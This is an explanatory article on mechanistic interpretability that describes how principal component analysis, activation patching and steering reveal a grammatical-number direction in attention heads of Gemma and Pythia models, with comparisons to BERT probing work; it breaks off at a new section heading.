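# Finding a direction for grammatical number in attention head outputs with principal component analysis

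## Attention heads, principal components and number agreement

Grammatical number is the distinction between singular and plural. English marks it on nouns (*key*, *keys*) and on present-tense verbs (*is*, *are*), and a verb has to match its subject. Large language models are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and they usually get this match right although nobody programmed the rule into them. These networks represent everything as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so whether the subject is singular or plural must show up somewhere as a difference between vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It became a tool for this problem when Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, applied it to one attention head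 of Google's Gemma 2B model and found singular and plural subjects on opposite sides of the first direction.

### The agreement task

In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because its subject, *key*, is singular, even though the noun next to the verb, *cabinets*, is plural. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb, as *cabinets* does, is a distractor. Linguists call a distractor an attractor when its number differs from the subject's, because speakers and models sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, trace the term "attractor" to the psycholinguists Bock and Miller.

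The rule for subject-verb agreement is simple, but it is hard to imitate with word statistics. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a model that uses only a fixed window of preceding words will eventually miss the subject. Making the verb agree with the latest noun avoids this problem and works for most sentences, but it fails whenever that noun is an attractor. To be right every time, a model needs some equivalent of the notion *subject*, which depends on sentence structure rather than word order. This is why linguists treat agreement as evidence for abstract structure in human language, and why it became a test for neural networks.

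Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, set the test up on a large scale. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, cut each off just before a present-tense verb, and used 9% of them to train an LSTM (long short-term memory network, which processes a sentence word by word and updates one running state) to classify the coming verb as singular or plural. It erred on 0.83% of the test sentences. That figure means little by itself, because most sentences are short and the verb often stands next to its subject, so a version of the network that received only the nouns got about 95% right. The results are more informative for sentences where the last noun before the verb was an attractor. There the latest-noun rule always fails, the nouns-only networks erred on 40% to 46% of sentences, and the full network erred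 on 5.4% for plural subjects and 6.5% for singular ones. With four attractors between subject and verb, the full network erred on only 17.6%.

That network was trained on the same task it was tested on. When Linzen and colleagues trained one only on next-word prediction, it did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and they concluded that this kind of training was not enough to teach agreement. Linzen and Baroni review experiments from 2018 that contradicted this conclusion, in which Gulordava and colleagues got high accuracy from LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Gulordava's group also replaced the content words of the sentences with random words of the same category, producing grammatical nonsense like "colorless green ideas". In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) reran the English part with the same model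 and measured 78.1% accuracy on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones, where guessing would give 50%. The drop is modest, so meaning and familiar word combinations account for only a small part of the performance.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turned an older collection of psycholinguistic test sentences into templates that generate many sentence pairs for studying what happens inside a model. For example, "The author near the senators" takes *is*, and "The authors near the senators" takes *are*. These form a minimal pair because they differ only in the number of the subject. Any difference between the model's vectors at the distractor, *senators*, must therefore come from the subject. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) adapted these templates to study pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion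 parameters. It used 400 minimal pairs to search for the relevant parts of the model and another 192 to evaluate them. The fully trained model got both sentences right in 94.8% of the pairs, and all its errors were on pairs whose distractor had the opposite number.

### The residual stream and the output of a head

A transformer, the design behind Gemma, Pythia and nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vector at each token position starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned for that token in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which combine vectors from different positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical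 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the one the model rates most likely to come next.

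After "The key to the cabinets", the model predicts the verb from the residual stream at *cabinets*. That position starts with the embedding of a plural noun, but the verb must agree with the singular *key*, three positions earlier. Attention heads can move the subject's number to *cabinets*, but MLPs cannot, because they process each position separately. Yao and colleagues therefore expect any mechanism for agreement to have at least three steps: it registers the subject's number, moves it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and raises the score of the matching verb form. The head outputs in which researchers look for number belong to the second step.

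A head computes its output at position *i* from the residual stream vectors x_j at that position and all earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues write the calculation in three lines, leaving aside the normalisation that rescales the vectors before each layer:

1. v_j = W_V x_j. The matrix W_V turns each position's vector into a shorter one, the value vector.
2. r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The head averages the value vectors, with weights A_ij.
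3. h_i = W_O r_i. The output matrix W_O turns the average back into a vector of full length, and the model adds this head output to the residual stream at position *i*.

The head computes the attention weights A_ij from the same vectors. It multiplies x_i by one matrix to get a query vector and each x_j by another to get a key vector (unrelated to the noun *key* in the example). It then takes the dot product of the query with every key and applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and sum to one. If nearly all the weight at *cabinets* falls on *key*, the output is close to W_O W_V x_key, a fixed linear function of the residual stream at the subject. A head can also read the number from a position between the two words, where an earlier part of the model has already placed it.

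The shapes of the two matrices limit where the output can lie. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, give the dimensions of pythia-1b as 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 entries and 8 heads per layer, which leaves 2,048 / 8 = 256 entries for each head's value vectors. W_O therefore has 2,048 rows and 256 columns. Multiplying it by r_i produces a weighted sum of those columns, so the head's output always lies in the same subspace of the residual stream, which has at most 256 dimensions. A head's output is a convenient place to search because this subspace is small and the output contains only what this head has added, without the embedding of *cabinets* or the outputs of other heads.

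We can't tell from the individual entries of the vector which direction in that subspace to look at. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behavior. In their terms, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Grammatical number could lie along any direction, with a small contribution from each of the 2,048 entries, so a method for finding it should not depend on the axes.

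### Principal component analysis

PCA meets that condition. The method goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the standard derivation. Here the data are the outputs h_1, …, h_n of one head at the last position of *n* sentences.

1. Centre them. Compute the mean m and subtract it: c_k = h_k − m.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_k c_k c_kᵀ. For any unit vector a, the variance of the data along a is aᵀSa.
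3. Find the unit vector that makes aᵀSa as large as possible. Setting the derivative of aᵀSa − λ(aᵀa − 1) to zero gives Sa = λa. The solution is thus an eigenvector of S, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1.
4. Project. The score of sentence *k* is the dot product c_k · a, a single number.

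(Statisticians often reserve the word "component" for the scores and call the entries of a the loadings. In work on language models PC1 usually means the direction, and it does so here.)

A made-up case with two dimensions and four sentences shows the steps. Suppose a head produced these outputs:

| Sentence beginning | Output | Centred | Score on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 |
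| The key to the cabinet | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 |
| The keys to the cabinets | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | +2.12 |
| The keys to the cabinet | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | +2.12 |

The mean is (3, 3). After centring, the squares of each coordinate add up to 10 and the products of the two coordinates add up to 8. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a covariance matrix with 10/3 on the diagonal and 8/3 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 6, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2/3. The first is PC1, which accounts for 6 / (6 + 2/3) = 90% of the total variance. Both sentences with *key* score −2.12 on PC1, and both with *keys* score +2.12.

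PCA uses only the vectors, not the sentence labels in the left-hand column, so shuffling the labels would not change the direction it returns. PC1 is a number direction here only because the invented outputs lie further apart by subject than by distractor. The minor direction, (1, −1)/√2, separates *cabinet* from *cabinets*, and it would have been PC1 if the gap between those two had been wide enough.

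The sign of the result is also arbitrary. If a satisfies Sa = λa, then so does −a, and different software may return either. The only way to tell which end is plural is to look at where sentences of known number fall.

Many users of PCA first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes sense when the coordinates have different units, such as centimetres and kilograms. For head outputs, the plain covariance version is the better choice. If all the vectors are rotated, PC1 rotates with them, whereas rescaling each coordinate would make the result depend on axes that have no meaning. In pythia-1b, the covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, but at most 256 of its eigenvalues can be nonzero because a head's output can vary in at most 256 dimensions.

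Number had appeared in a first principal component well before the Gemma work. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues ran PCA on the 50-dimensional word vectors that their LSTM had learned, and PC1 matched the number of the nouns almost perfectly. The network had received no labels for the nouns and no information about their spelling, such as a plural *-s*. But it was trained only to predict the number of verbs, which favors separating nouns by number, whereas a model trained only to predict the next word has many other things to encode.

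### Changing activations and measuring the effect

Jolliffe and Cadima classify the main uses of PCA as descriptive. A direction that cleanly separates singular from plural outputs might still have no influence on the verb, if no later part of the model uses it. Researchers test for influence by changing activations (the vectors inside the model) while the model runs. Giulianelli and colleagues did an early version of this with LSTMs. They trained classifiers to predict number from the network's internal state, used them to adjust that state mid-sentence, and saw a large rise in agreement accuracy.

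Researchers usually measure such an effect with the logit difference, logit(*is*) − logit(*are*), because scoring answers as right or wrong is too coarse. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the logit difference equals log(p(*is*) / p(*are*)). A difference of zero means no preference between the two forms, and a difference of 3.48 makes *is* about 32 times as probable as *are*.

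In **activation patching**, the experimenter runs the model on a source sentence and stores an activation, then runs the model on a destination sentence, replaces the activation computed there with the stored one, and records the change in the logit difference. Patching each head in turn at the last position shows which heads carry the number of the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method detects only what differs between the two sentences. A head whose output signals that a verb comes next, whether singular or plural, does the same thing in both sentences of a minimal pair, so patching it does not change the logit difference.

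Patching can also confine itself to one direction. CausalGym uses this form for all the methods it compares. With a unit vector a, a destination activation h_dest and a source activation h_src, the new activation is

h′ = h_dest + ((h_src − h_dest) · a) a.

After patching, the part along a has the source's value, and the part perpendicular to a is unchanged. In the toy example, patching from (5, 4) into (1, 2) along PC1 gives (4, 5), which is the output for *keys* with the original sentence's distractor.

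**Steering** adds a fixed multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αa, where the experimenter picks the coefficient α. Unlike swapping, it needs no second sentence. The sign of PC1 is arbitrary, but it matters here because steering with −a shifts the prediction the opposite way. In the swap formula, a appears twice, so its sign cancels.

**Mean ablation** removes information by replacing an activation with its average m over a dataset. The formula for ablating a single direction a is h′ = h + ((m − h) · a) a. If the dataset has as many singular as plural subjects, the average lies midway between the singular and plural averages, so it doesn't indicate either number. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation somewhat more principled than setting the activation to zero, since zero has no special meaning in the model. They prefer patching between real sentences, which tends to keep the model's activations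 closer to those it normally produces.

Yao and colleagues condense such experiments into two percentages. For a minimal pair, call one sentence the base and the other the source. The agreement gap G is the logit difference between the base's correct verb and the source's correct verb, averaged over all pairs. G_base is its value when the model runs on the base sentences and should be positive. G_source is its value on the source sentences, still scored in favour of the base's verb, and should be negative. Then

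necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

where G_ablated is the gap on the base sentences after mean ablation of some part of the model, and G_swapped is the gap after that part has taken its activations from the source sentences. A necessity of 100% means that ablation wipes out the preference altogether. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping this one part does as much as changing the subject noun itself.

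Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. An AND gate requires both inputs, so each is necessary but not sufficient, while either input is enough for an OR gate, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Some attention heads in language models resemble the inputs to an OR gate. They do little until a researcher disables another head, and then make up for part of the loss, about 70% of it in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Because of this compensation, an ablation experiment alone can make an important head look minor.

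The head that matters most for agreement in the finished pythia-1b is head 7 of layer 13. (The Gemma 2B head has the same layer and head number, which is a coincidence.) On the 192 test pairs Yao and colleagues measured G_base = +3.48 and G_source = −3.48. Mean ablation of the head brought the gap down to +1.15, and swapping its output took it to −1.25. So

necessity = (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67%

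sufficiency = (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 68%.

The model typically favours the right verb by odds of 32 to 1. Without the head's information, the odds fall to about 3 to 1. With the head's output taken from the other sentence, the model favours the wrong verb by about 3.5 to 1, even though its input is unchanged. The head is therefore the main route for number in this model but not the only one. Yao and colleagues found a second, weaker route in head 2 of layer 15.

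## The case for the leading component: the Gemma experiments

Ferrando and Costa-jussà wanted to know whether a model that gets agreement right in both English and Spanish uses the same parts for both languages. They used PCA only after other methods had led them to a single attention head. This order matters because the first principal component of an arbitrary set of activations could reflect almost anything, whereas theirs came from a head that already had a measured effect on the verb.

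Most of the work concerns Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens includes many Spanish words as single tokens, which makes patching easier because the two sentences have to match position by position. The English sentences come from CausalGym, but they have a relative clause where the earlier examples had a prepositional phrase. For example, "The executive that embarrassed the manager" takes *has*, and "The executives that embarrassed the manager" takes *have*, with *manager* as the distractor in both. Since *embarrassed* has the same form after singular and plural subjects, the subject noun is the only word that differs between the two sentences.

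### From the subject to one head

Ferrando and Costa-jussà began with activation patching between the two sentences of each pair, first in the residual stream. Patching at the subject noun in the early layers strongly shifts the prediction towards the other verb form, as expected, because at that depth it is nearly the same as swapping the word itself. In the middle layers, patching at *that* and at *embarrassed* also has an effect, so some information about the subject's number has reached these later words by then. The attention heads of layer 13 carry this information to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. The MLPs at that position then act on it, especially the MLP of layer 13, which comes after that layer's attention heads.

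Patching each head separately at the last position narrowed this down. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) moves the logit difference more than any other head. L17H4 has the second-largest effect, and L17H7 shifts the logit difference away from the correct verb.

Head L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, but the more important L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. L13H7 may collect grammatical number from several positions that already carry it, such as *that* and *embarrassed*. The patching results fit this explanation, but they don't establish which positions supply the number.

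A second method, direct logit attribution, measures what each component contributes to the logits without any help from later components. Since the residual stream is a sum of outputs, the direct contribution of an output c to the preference for *has* is, apart from a normalisation step,

c · (u_has − u_have),

where u_has and u_have are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two verbs. By this measure, the attention heads of layers 13 and 17 matter, but the MLPs of layers 13 to 16 contribute most of the preference, and the MLP of layer 13 contributes the largest share. So L13H7 has a large total effect, while most of the direct push on the verb comes from MLPs that run after it. That pattern suggests a relay, in which the head supplies the number and the MLPs turn it into a higher score for the right verb.

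### The neurons that turn the signal into a verb

Within the layer-13 MLP, one neuron out of about 16,000 accounts for most of the contribution. To see what this neuron, number 2069, does with the head's output, one has to know that Gemma's MLPs are gated. For an input vector x, a gated neuron computes the value

n = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

and adds n w_out to the residual stream. The function g is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor therefore works as a gate that is open or shut, and when it is open the second factor decides the sign of n. In an ordinary MLP a neuron's value can hardly go below zero, so the neuron has a single effect that is weaker or stronger. A gated neuron can have two opposite effects, because a negative n reverses the vector that it adds.

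At positive values, neuron 2069 raises the scores of *are*, *were* and the beginnings of *aren't* and *weren't*, and lowers those of singular forms. At negative values, it raises the scores of *is*, *has* and *was* and lowers those of plural forms. It has the same effect on the Spanish verbs in the experiments. It doesn't separate singular from plural perfectly, since the tokens it promotes most at negative values include a few plurals from other languages, such as the Italian *sembrano* ("they seem").

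Ferrando and Costa-jussà then connected the neuron to the head. For every sentence, they took the dot product of L13H7's output with w_in, the neuron's input weights. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The signs thus agree along the whole chain. A singular subject leads to a head output with a negative dot product, this pushes the neuron towards a negative value, and a negative value promotes singular verbs. (The neuron's actual input is the whole residual stream, so the dot product measures only the head's share of it.)

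Three neurons in the layer-16 MLP show a similar pattern. The same head output that sets the sign of one neuron also switches another, neuron 1138 in the last layer, on or off. When the subject is singular, the output has a negative dot product with this neuron's gate weights, so the gate stays shut. With a plural subject, the gate opens, the neuron takes a negative value, and it promotes plural verb forms in several languages other than English, such as Spanish *continúan* ("they continue").

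### The first component in English and in Spanish

The dot products depend on the choice of neuron, but PCA of the head's outputs does not depend on any later part of the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected the outputs of L13H7 at the last position, computed their principal components and plotted the sentences on the first two. PC1 clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects.

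They repeated the analysis in Spanish. GPT-4 supplied nouns and verbs, and they discarded every word that the model splits into several tokens. A typical pair is "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"), which takes *era* ("was"), and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante", which takes *eran* ("were"). The article and the verb of the relative clause change with number, as the subject noun does, so the model could get the number from three places. This makes the Spanish task somewhat easier than the English one.

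Patching identified the same three heads. L13H7 and L17H4 again support the correct verb, and L17H7 opposes it. The layer-17 MLP differs most between the languages. It contributes notably more in Spanish and contains the neuron for non-English plurals. PC1 also separated singular from plural subjects in the Spanish outputs of L13H7.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded from these results that the head writes the subject's number into a one-dimensional subspace, from which later neurons read it. If they are right, and the subspace is the same in both languages, a direction computed from English sentences alone should change Spanish verbs.

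### Steering Spanish verbs with an English direction

They tested this by steering. At the last position of a Spanish sentence, they replaced the output h of L13H7 with

h′ = h ± α a,

where a is the PC1 of the head's outputs on English sentences. With the sign of a that they used, adding it should favour plural verbs and subtracting it should favour singular ones.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the coefficient α differently in the two versions of their paper. In the version published at the EMNLP conference, they computed PC1 from 50 English examples and chose α so that the added vector was as long as the head's output. In the longer version, they computed PC1 from the English training examples and chose α on a separate validation set.

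Matching the length is convenient, but it does not tie the size of the push to the distance between singular and plural outputs. In the toy data from the PCA example, the output (1, 2), for a singular subject, has a length of 2.24 and a score of −2.12 on PC1. Adding a vector of the same length along PC1 brings the score to +0.12, barely past the midpoint. The plural output (4, 5) has a length of 6.40 and a score of +2.12. Subtracting a vector of that length brings the score to −4.28, about twice as far out as any real singular output. The first push may be too weak to show the effect of a good direction, and the second gives the model an output that no normal sentence produces.

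In Gemma 2B, the test succeeded in both directions. For Spanish sentences with singular subjects, adding the English PC1 reversed the average logit difference to favor the plural verb. For plural subjects, subtracting PC1 made the average favor the singular verb. Neither version reports how many individual sentences flipped.

In one example, the model's ten most likely next tokens before steering included three singular forms: *era* in fourth place, *es* ("is") in ninth and *fue* ("was") in tenth. After steering, all three dropped out of the top ten, and the plural forms *son* ("are") and *eran* entered it in seventh and tenth place. Most of the other tokens, such as *se*, *de* and *en*, stayed near their old ranks, so steering did not simply scramble the prediction, at least in this sentence.

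The longer version of the paper extends the analysis to Gemma 7B, a larger model from the same generation as Gemma 2B, and to Gemma 2 2B, which is from the next generation despite its similar name.

| Model | Main head at the last position | Does PC1 separate singular from plural subjects? | Effect of the English PC1 on Spanish verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | L13H7 | Yes, in both languages | Flips the average preference in both directions |
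| Gemma 2 2B | L19H3 | Yes, in both languages | Flips it for plural subjects, only weakens it for singular ones |
| Gemma 7B | L22H6 | Yes, in both languages | No steering result reported |

The flip in Gemma 2 2B was incomplete, possibly because the push was too small for singular subjects, the model had a stronger initial bias toward singular verbs, or other components carried enough information about number to offset the change. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not decide between these explanations. Their evidence is stronger for the separation on PC1, which appears in all three models, than for the effect of PC1 on the verb, which they tested in two models and found complete in one.

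### Why the leading component is a reasonable place to look

PCA needs no labels, which saves work and, more importantly, makes its results less likely to mislead. In the 256-dimensional output space of a pythia-1b head, for instance, a trained classifier can normally separate 50 sentences perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, because there are more dimensions than sentences. Perfect separation of the training sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier has found a direction for number. PC1 is computed without labels, so if it were unrelated to number, the chance of all 25 singular sentences falling on one side of it and all 25 plural sentences on the other would be less than one in a trillion.

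PCA also requires no training, only a few dozen activations from the head. The calculation has one solution up to its sign, with no learning rate, random starting point or stopping rule to choose. Supervised methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, involve these choices and also need the model's output to learn from.

The leading component might not represent number, because something else might vary more. This risk is smaller for the output of one head than for the full residual stream. L13H7 was chosen because patching had already shown that its output changes the verb more than any other head's does. If the head mainly passes on the subject's number at this position, number should account for much of the variation in its output.

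The design of the sentences helps as well. Every minimal pair contributes one singular and one plural subject, so the two classes are equally large. Let d be the average plural output minus the average singular output, and let p be the share of plural sentences. The difference between the classes then adds

p(1 − p)(d · a)²

to the variance along a unit direction a. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the classes are balanced. With 90% singular subjects, as might happen in a sample of ordinary text, it drops to 0.09, and number contributes only about a third as much variance as before. The pairs also ensure that a noun or verb that makes one output unusual appears with both numbers. Such a word can add variance of its own, but it cannot pull the singular and plural averages apart merely by occurring more often in one class.

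The transfer to Spanish is the best evidence that PC1 captured number and not some accident of the English data. The first component of 50 English sentences might, for example, have separated one group of nouns from another, but such a direction would be unlikely to turn *era* into *eran*. Number is the most obvious property that both sets of sentences share and that determines which of these verbs is correct.

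### What the experiments showed and what they left to inference

The claim that L13H7 writes number into a one-dimensional subspace goes further than the PCA result. Separation on PC1 shows that number is present along that direction, but not that it is absent from the others. A plot of the first two components omits the other dimensions of the head's output, which might hold information that later neurons use. PC1 also may not point along d, the vector between the two class averages, because other variation in the outputs can tilt it. The share of d's squared length that falls on PC1, (d · a)²/‖d‖², would show how closely the two align, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report it.

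The link between PC1 and the neurons is also indirect. The dot products show that neuron 2069 responds to the head's output with the right sign, and the plot shows that PC1 separates the same outputs. Both could be true even if PC1 and the neuron's input weights pointed in fairly different directions, because different directions can separate the same two groups. A dot product between PC1 and the input weights would show how closely they align, but neither version gives one. Steering provides some of the missing evidence, because a push along PC1 changes the verb, but it doesn't identify which neurons produce the change. How much steering can show about the model's normal processing is a separate question.

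Neither the text nor the captions of the two versions report three further checks.

The simplest is the share of the variance that PC1 explains. The two classes might separate cleanly whether that share is 90% for L13H7, as in the toy example, or 30%. At 30%, most of the variance in the head's output would still need an explanation.

The second missing check is ablation. Ablating only PC1 would show whether the agreement behaviour depends on this direction, and ablating everything except PC1 would show whether the rest of the output matters. Yao and colleagues later ran both tests on the main agreement head of pythia-1b, but they used a direction found with DAS.

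Finally, the experiments don't include a comparison with random directions. A vector as long as the head's whole output is a large disturbance, so some of its effect could come from its size alone. This is not very plausible for Gemma 2B, because a random vector would be unlikely to flip verbs towards the plural when added and towards the singular when subtracted. Testing a few random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of the effect comes from size.

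These gaps do not make the main finding doubtful, because patching, the neuron weights, PC1 and steering are different kinds of evidence for a number signal in the output of L13H7. The claim that PC1 captures the whole signal is still an inference.

### Earlier and later uses of PCA for concept directions

Before Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied the method to a head output, others had used it on different kinds of vectors. In the influential *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for a gender direction in 300-dimensional word embeddings that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. A single difference, such as *woman* minus *man*, is an unreliable guide to gender because words have other uses. *Man* can be an exclamation, for example, and *grandfather* can be a verb. The researchers therefore ran PCA on the difference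 vectors for ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*.

One component explained most of the variance. To test whether this was meaningful, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) repeated the calculation with ten random vectors and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. Random vectors in 300 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each component explains roughly a tenth of the variance, with a slow decline from the first to the last. For the gender components, the explained variance instead dropped sharply after the first.

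They used the direction to remove gender from words that should be neutral, such as occupations. The procedure subtracts the part of a word's vector along the gender direction and rescales the rest to unit length. It closely resembles ablating a single direction, although its purpose was to correct the embeddings, not to find out how a model works.

The Gemma work used PCA on the activations themselves. PCA can instead be run on the differences between paired activations, which removes whatever the two members of a pair share. In the toy data, the two sentences about *cabinets* have outputs (1, 2) and (4, 5), and the two about *cabinet* have (2, 1) and (5, 4). Subtracting singular from plural gives (−1, 1) for both pairs, so the effect of the distractor disappears. However, someone has to supply the pairs, which is a weak form of labelling. Centring can also cause a problem. Ordinary PCA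 subtracts the mean, and if every difference runs from singular to plural, that leaves only two zero vectors in this example. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by centring each pair on its own midpoint, which leaves one vector on either side.

In 2023 several groups applied PCA to the activations of language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a direction that separates positive from negative words. They filled a template about a movie with adjectives such as *incredible* and *horrible* and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They compared five methods: PC1, the difference between the class averages, a clustering method, a trained classifier and DAS. PCA doesn't use the positive and negative labels, but in the first layer of the small model GPT-2, PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.95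 with the difference of averages, which does use them. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and PC1's similarity to a random direction was 0.01.

However, some directions were more effective than others. In pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues patched along each direction between positive and negative prompts. A 100% change in the logit difference corresponds to a complete swap of sentiment.

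| Direction | Template sentences | Real movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Difference of averages | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Classifier | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| Clustering | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| PC1 | 62.7% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Each figure is the best result across the model's layers. PC1 scores lowest among the real methods in both columns, but far above a random direction. The Gemma steering lacks a random-direction control, and the comparison here makes it easier to believe that a first component can have a specific effect. PC1's lower scores than the other methods also suggest that it may miss part of what the model uses. These activations came from the residual stream rather than one selected head, so it is unclear whether PC1 would fall equally far behind on grammatical number.

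*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models for true and false statements. In datasets that varied little except in truth, true and false statements separated along the first two components. The first component from statements about cities also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including more varied ones. But for some statements and their negations, the axes of separation were almost perpendicular, so a direction that worked for one set was of little use for the other. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that two components accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variance when the data included negated statements. The first component from a narrow set of sentences can therefore look like the direction for a concept but cover only part of it.

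*Representation Engineering* (2023) turned PCA into a general method, called linear artificial tomography, and used honesty as its main worked example. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the experimenter asks the model to consider how much of a concept is present in a text, records its activations for contrasting texts, and computes the principal direction of the differences. The experimenter can then project new activations onto this direction to monitor the concept, or change activations along it to control the model. A supervised classifier can replace PCA in this procedure.

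In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used PCA to check a direction that they had found by other means. They took the average residual stream vector at the last token of questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory, such as the name of a capital city. When they plotted the activations with PCA, the two kinds of question formed separate groups in all four base models that they plotted. They also reported that PC1 captured most of the difference between the two averages. Essentially the same comparison, between PC1 and d, would have strengthened the case for number.

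Hong and colleagues then steered the four models on six benchmarks, towards reasoning for the reasoning tests and towards memory for the others, with a coefficient tuned on validation questions. Scores rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in two. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points. Gemma2-9B had the largest, rising from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of a broad knowledge test.

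It is harder to say what this direction represents than it is for the number direction. GPT-4o sorted the test's questions into the two groups by scoring them from 0 to 1, and questions that scored above 0.5 counted as reasoning. It was instructed to add half a point whenever a question contained numerical values, so the direction might partly reflect the presence of numerals. Against this, Hong and colleagues point out that the same direction separates the two kinds of question across subjects, languages and answer formats. But no set of minimal pairs exists in which only the need for reasoning changes. Grammatical number is an unusually favourable case for finding a concept with PCA because *the executive* and *the executives* differ in a single, well-defined property.

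## The case for choosing a direction by its effect on the output

PCA chooses a direction without using any information about what happens after the head. On the rival view, a direction is the number direction when changing activations along it changes the verb, even if activations vary much more along other directions. Steering tested the Gemma component in this way, but only after PCA had chosen it. The methods described here choose a direction by its effect on the output, and they grew out of earlier work on a different kind of model.

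### Readable and used encodings in BERT

A common way to look for number inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a word is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, number can be recovered from the activation. But Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that the model may not use that information. They called an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions and spurious if it does not. To tell the two apart, they erased the encoding and checked whether the model got worse at a task that requires number.

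Their model was BERT, an early transformer from Google with 12 layers and activations of 768 entries. Gemma and Pythia continue a text, but BERT fills in a masked word from the words on both sides, so the task was to choose the right form of a masked verb. The sentences came from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues.

The erasure works in rounds. The experimenter trains a linear probe with weight vector θ and removes the part of every activation r that lies along it:

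r′ = r − ((r · θ) / ‖θ‖²) θ.

The procedure then trains a new probe for number on what is left and removes that probe's direction too. It repeats this until no linear probe can detect number. For subject nouns, this meant removing between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. These counts don't measure how many dimensions BERT uses for number, because the procedure removes encodings of number whether or not BERT uses them.

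Erasing grammatical number at the subject noun lowered agreement accuracy by 27 to 32 percentage points in the embeddings and the first five layers. The loss shrank to 4 points at layer 8 and to nothing from layer 9 on. Erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy by at most 4 points up to layer 8, and then by 29, 33 and 23 points in the last three layers. By then the information had moved from the noun to the verb. Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the embeddings and by at most 1 point in later layers, so the losses were not due only to how many directions were removed.

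Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it could decode number from nouns, verbs and masked verbs. Yet erasing the probe's directions at the masked verb had little effect on BERT's choice of verb form. Erasing directions learned from nouns alone had no effect at the verb, and erasing directions learned from verbs had none at the noun. A probe can therefore decode number along directions that the model does not need at the position where they are erased.

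Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to find how number information gets from the subject to the verb. Blocking only the verb's attention to the subject lowered performance by about 10 points at most, whereas blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words, and the same may be true of the information that reaches the main Gemma head.

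### Reversing the number of the subject

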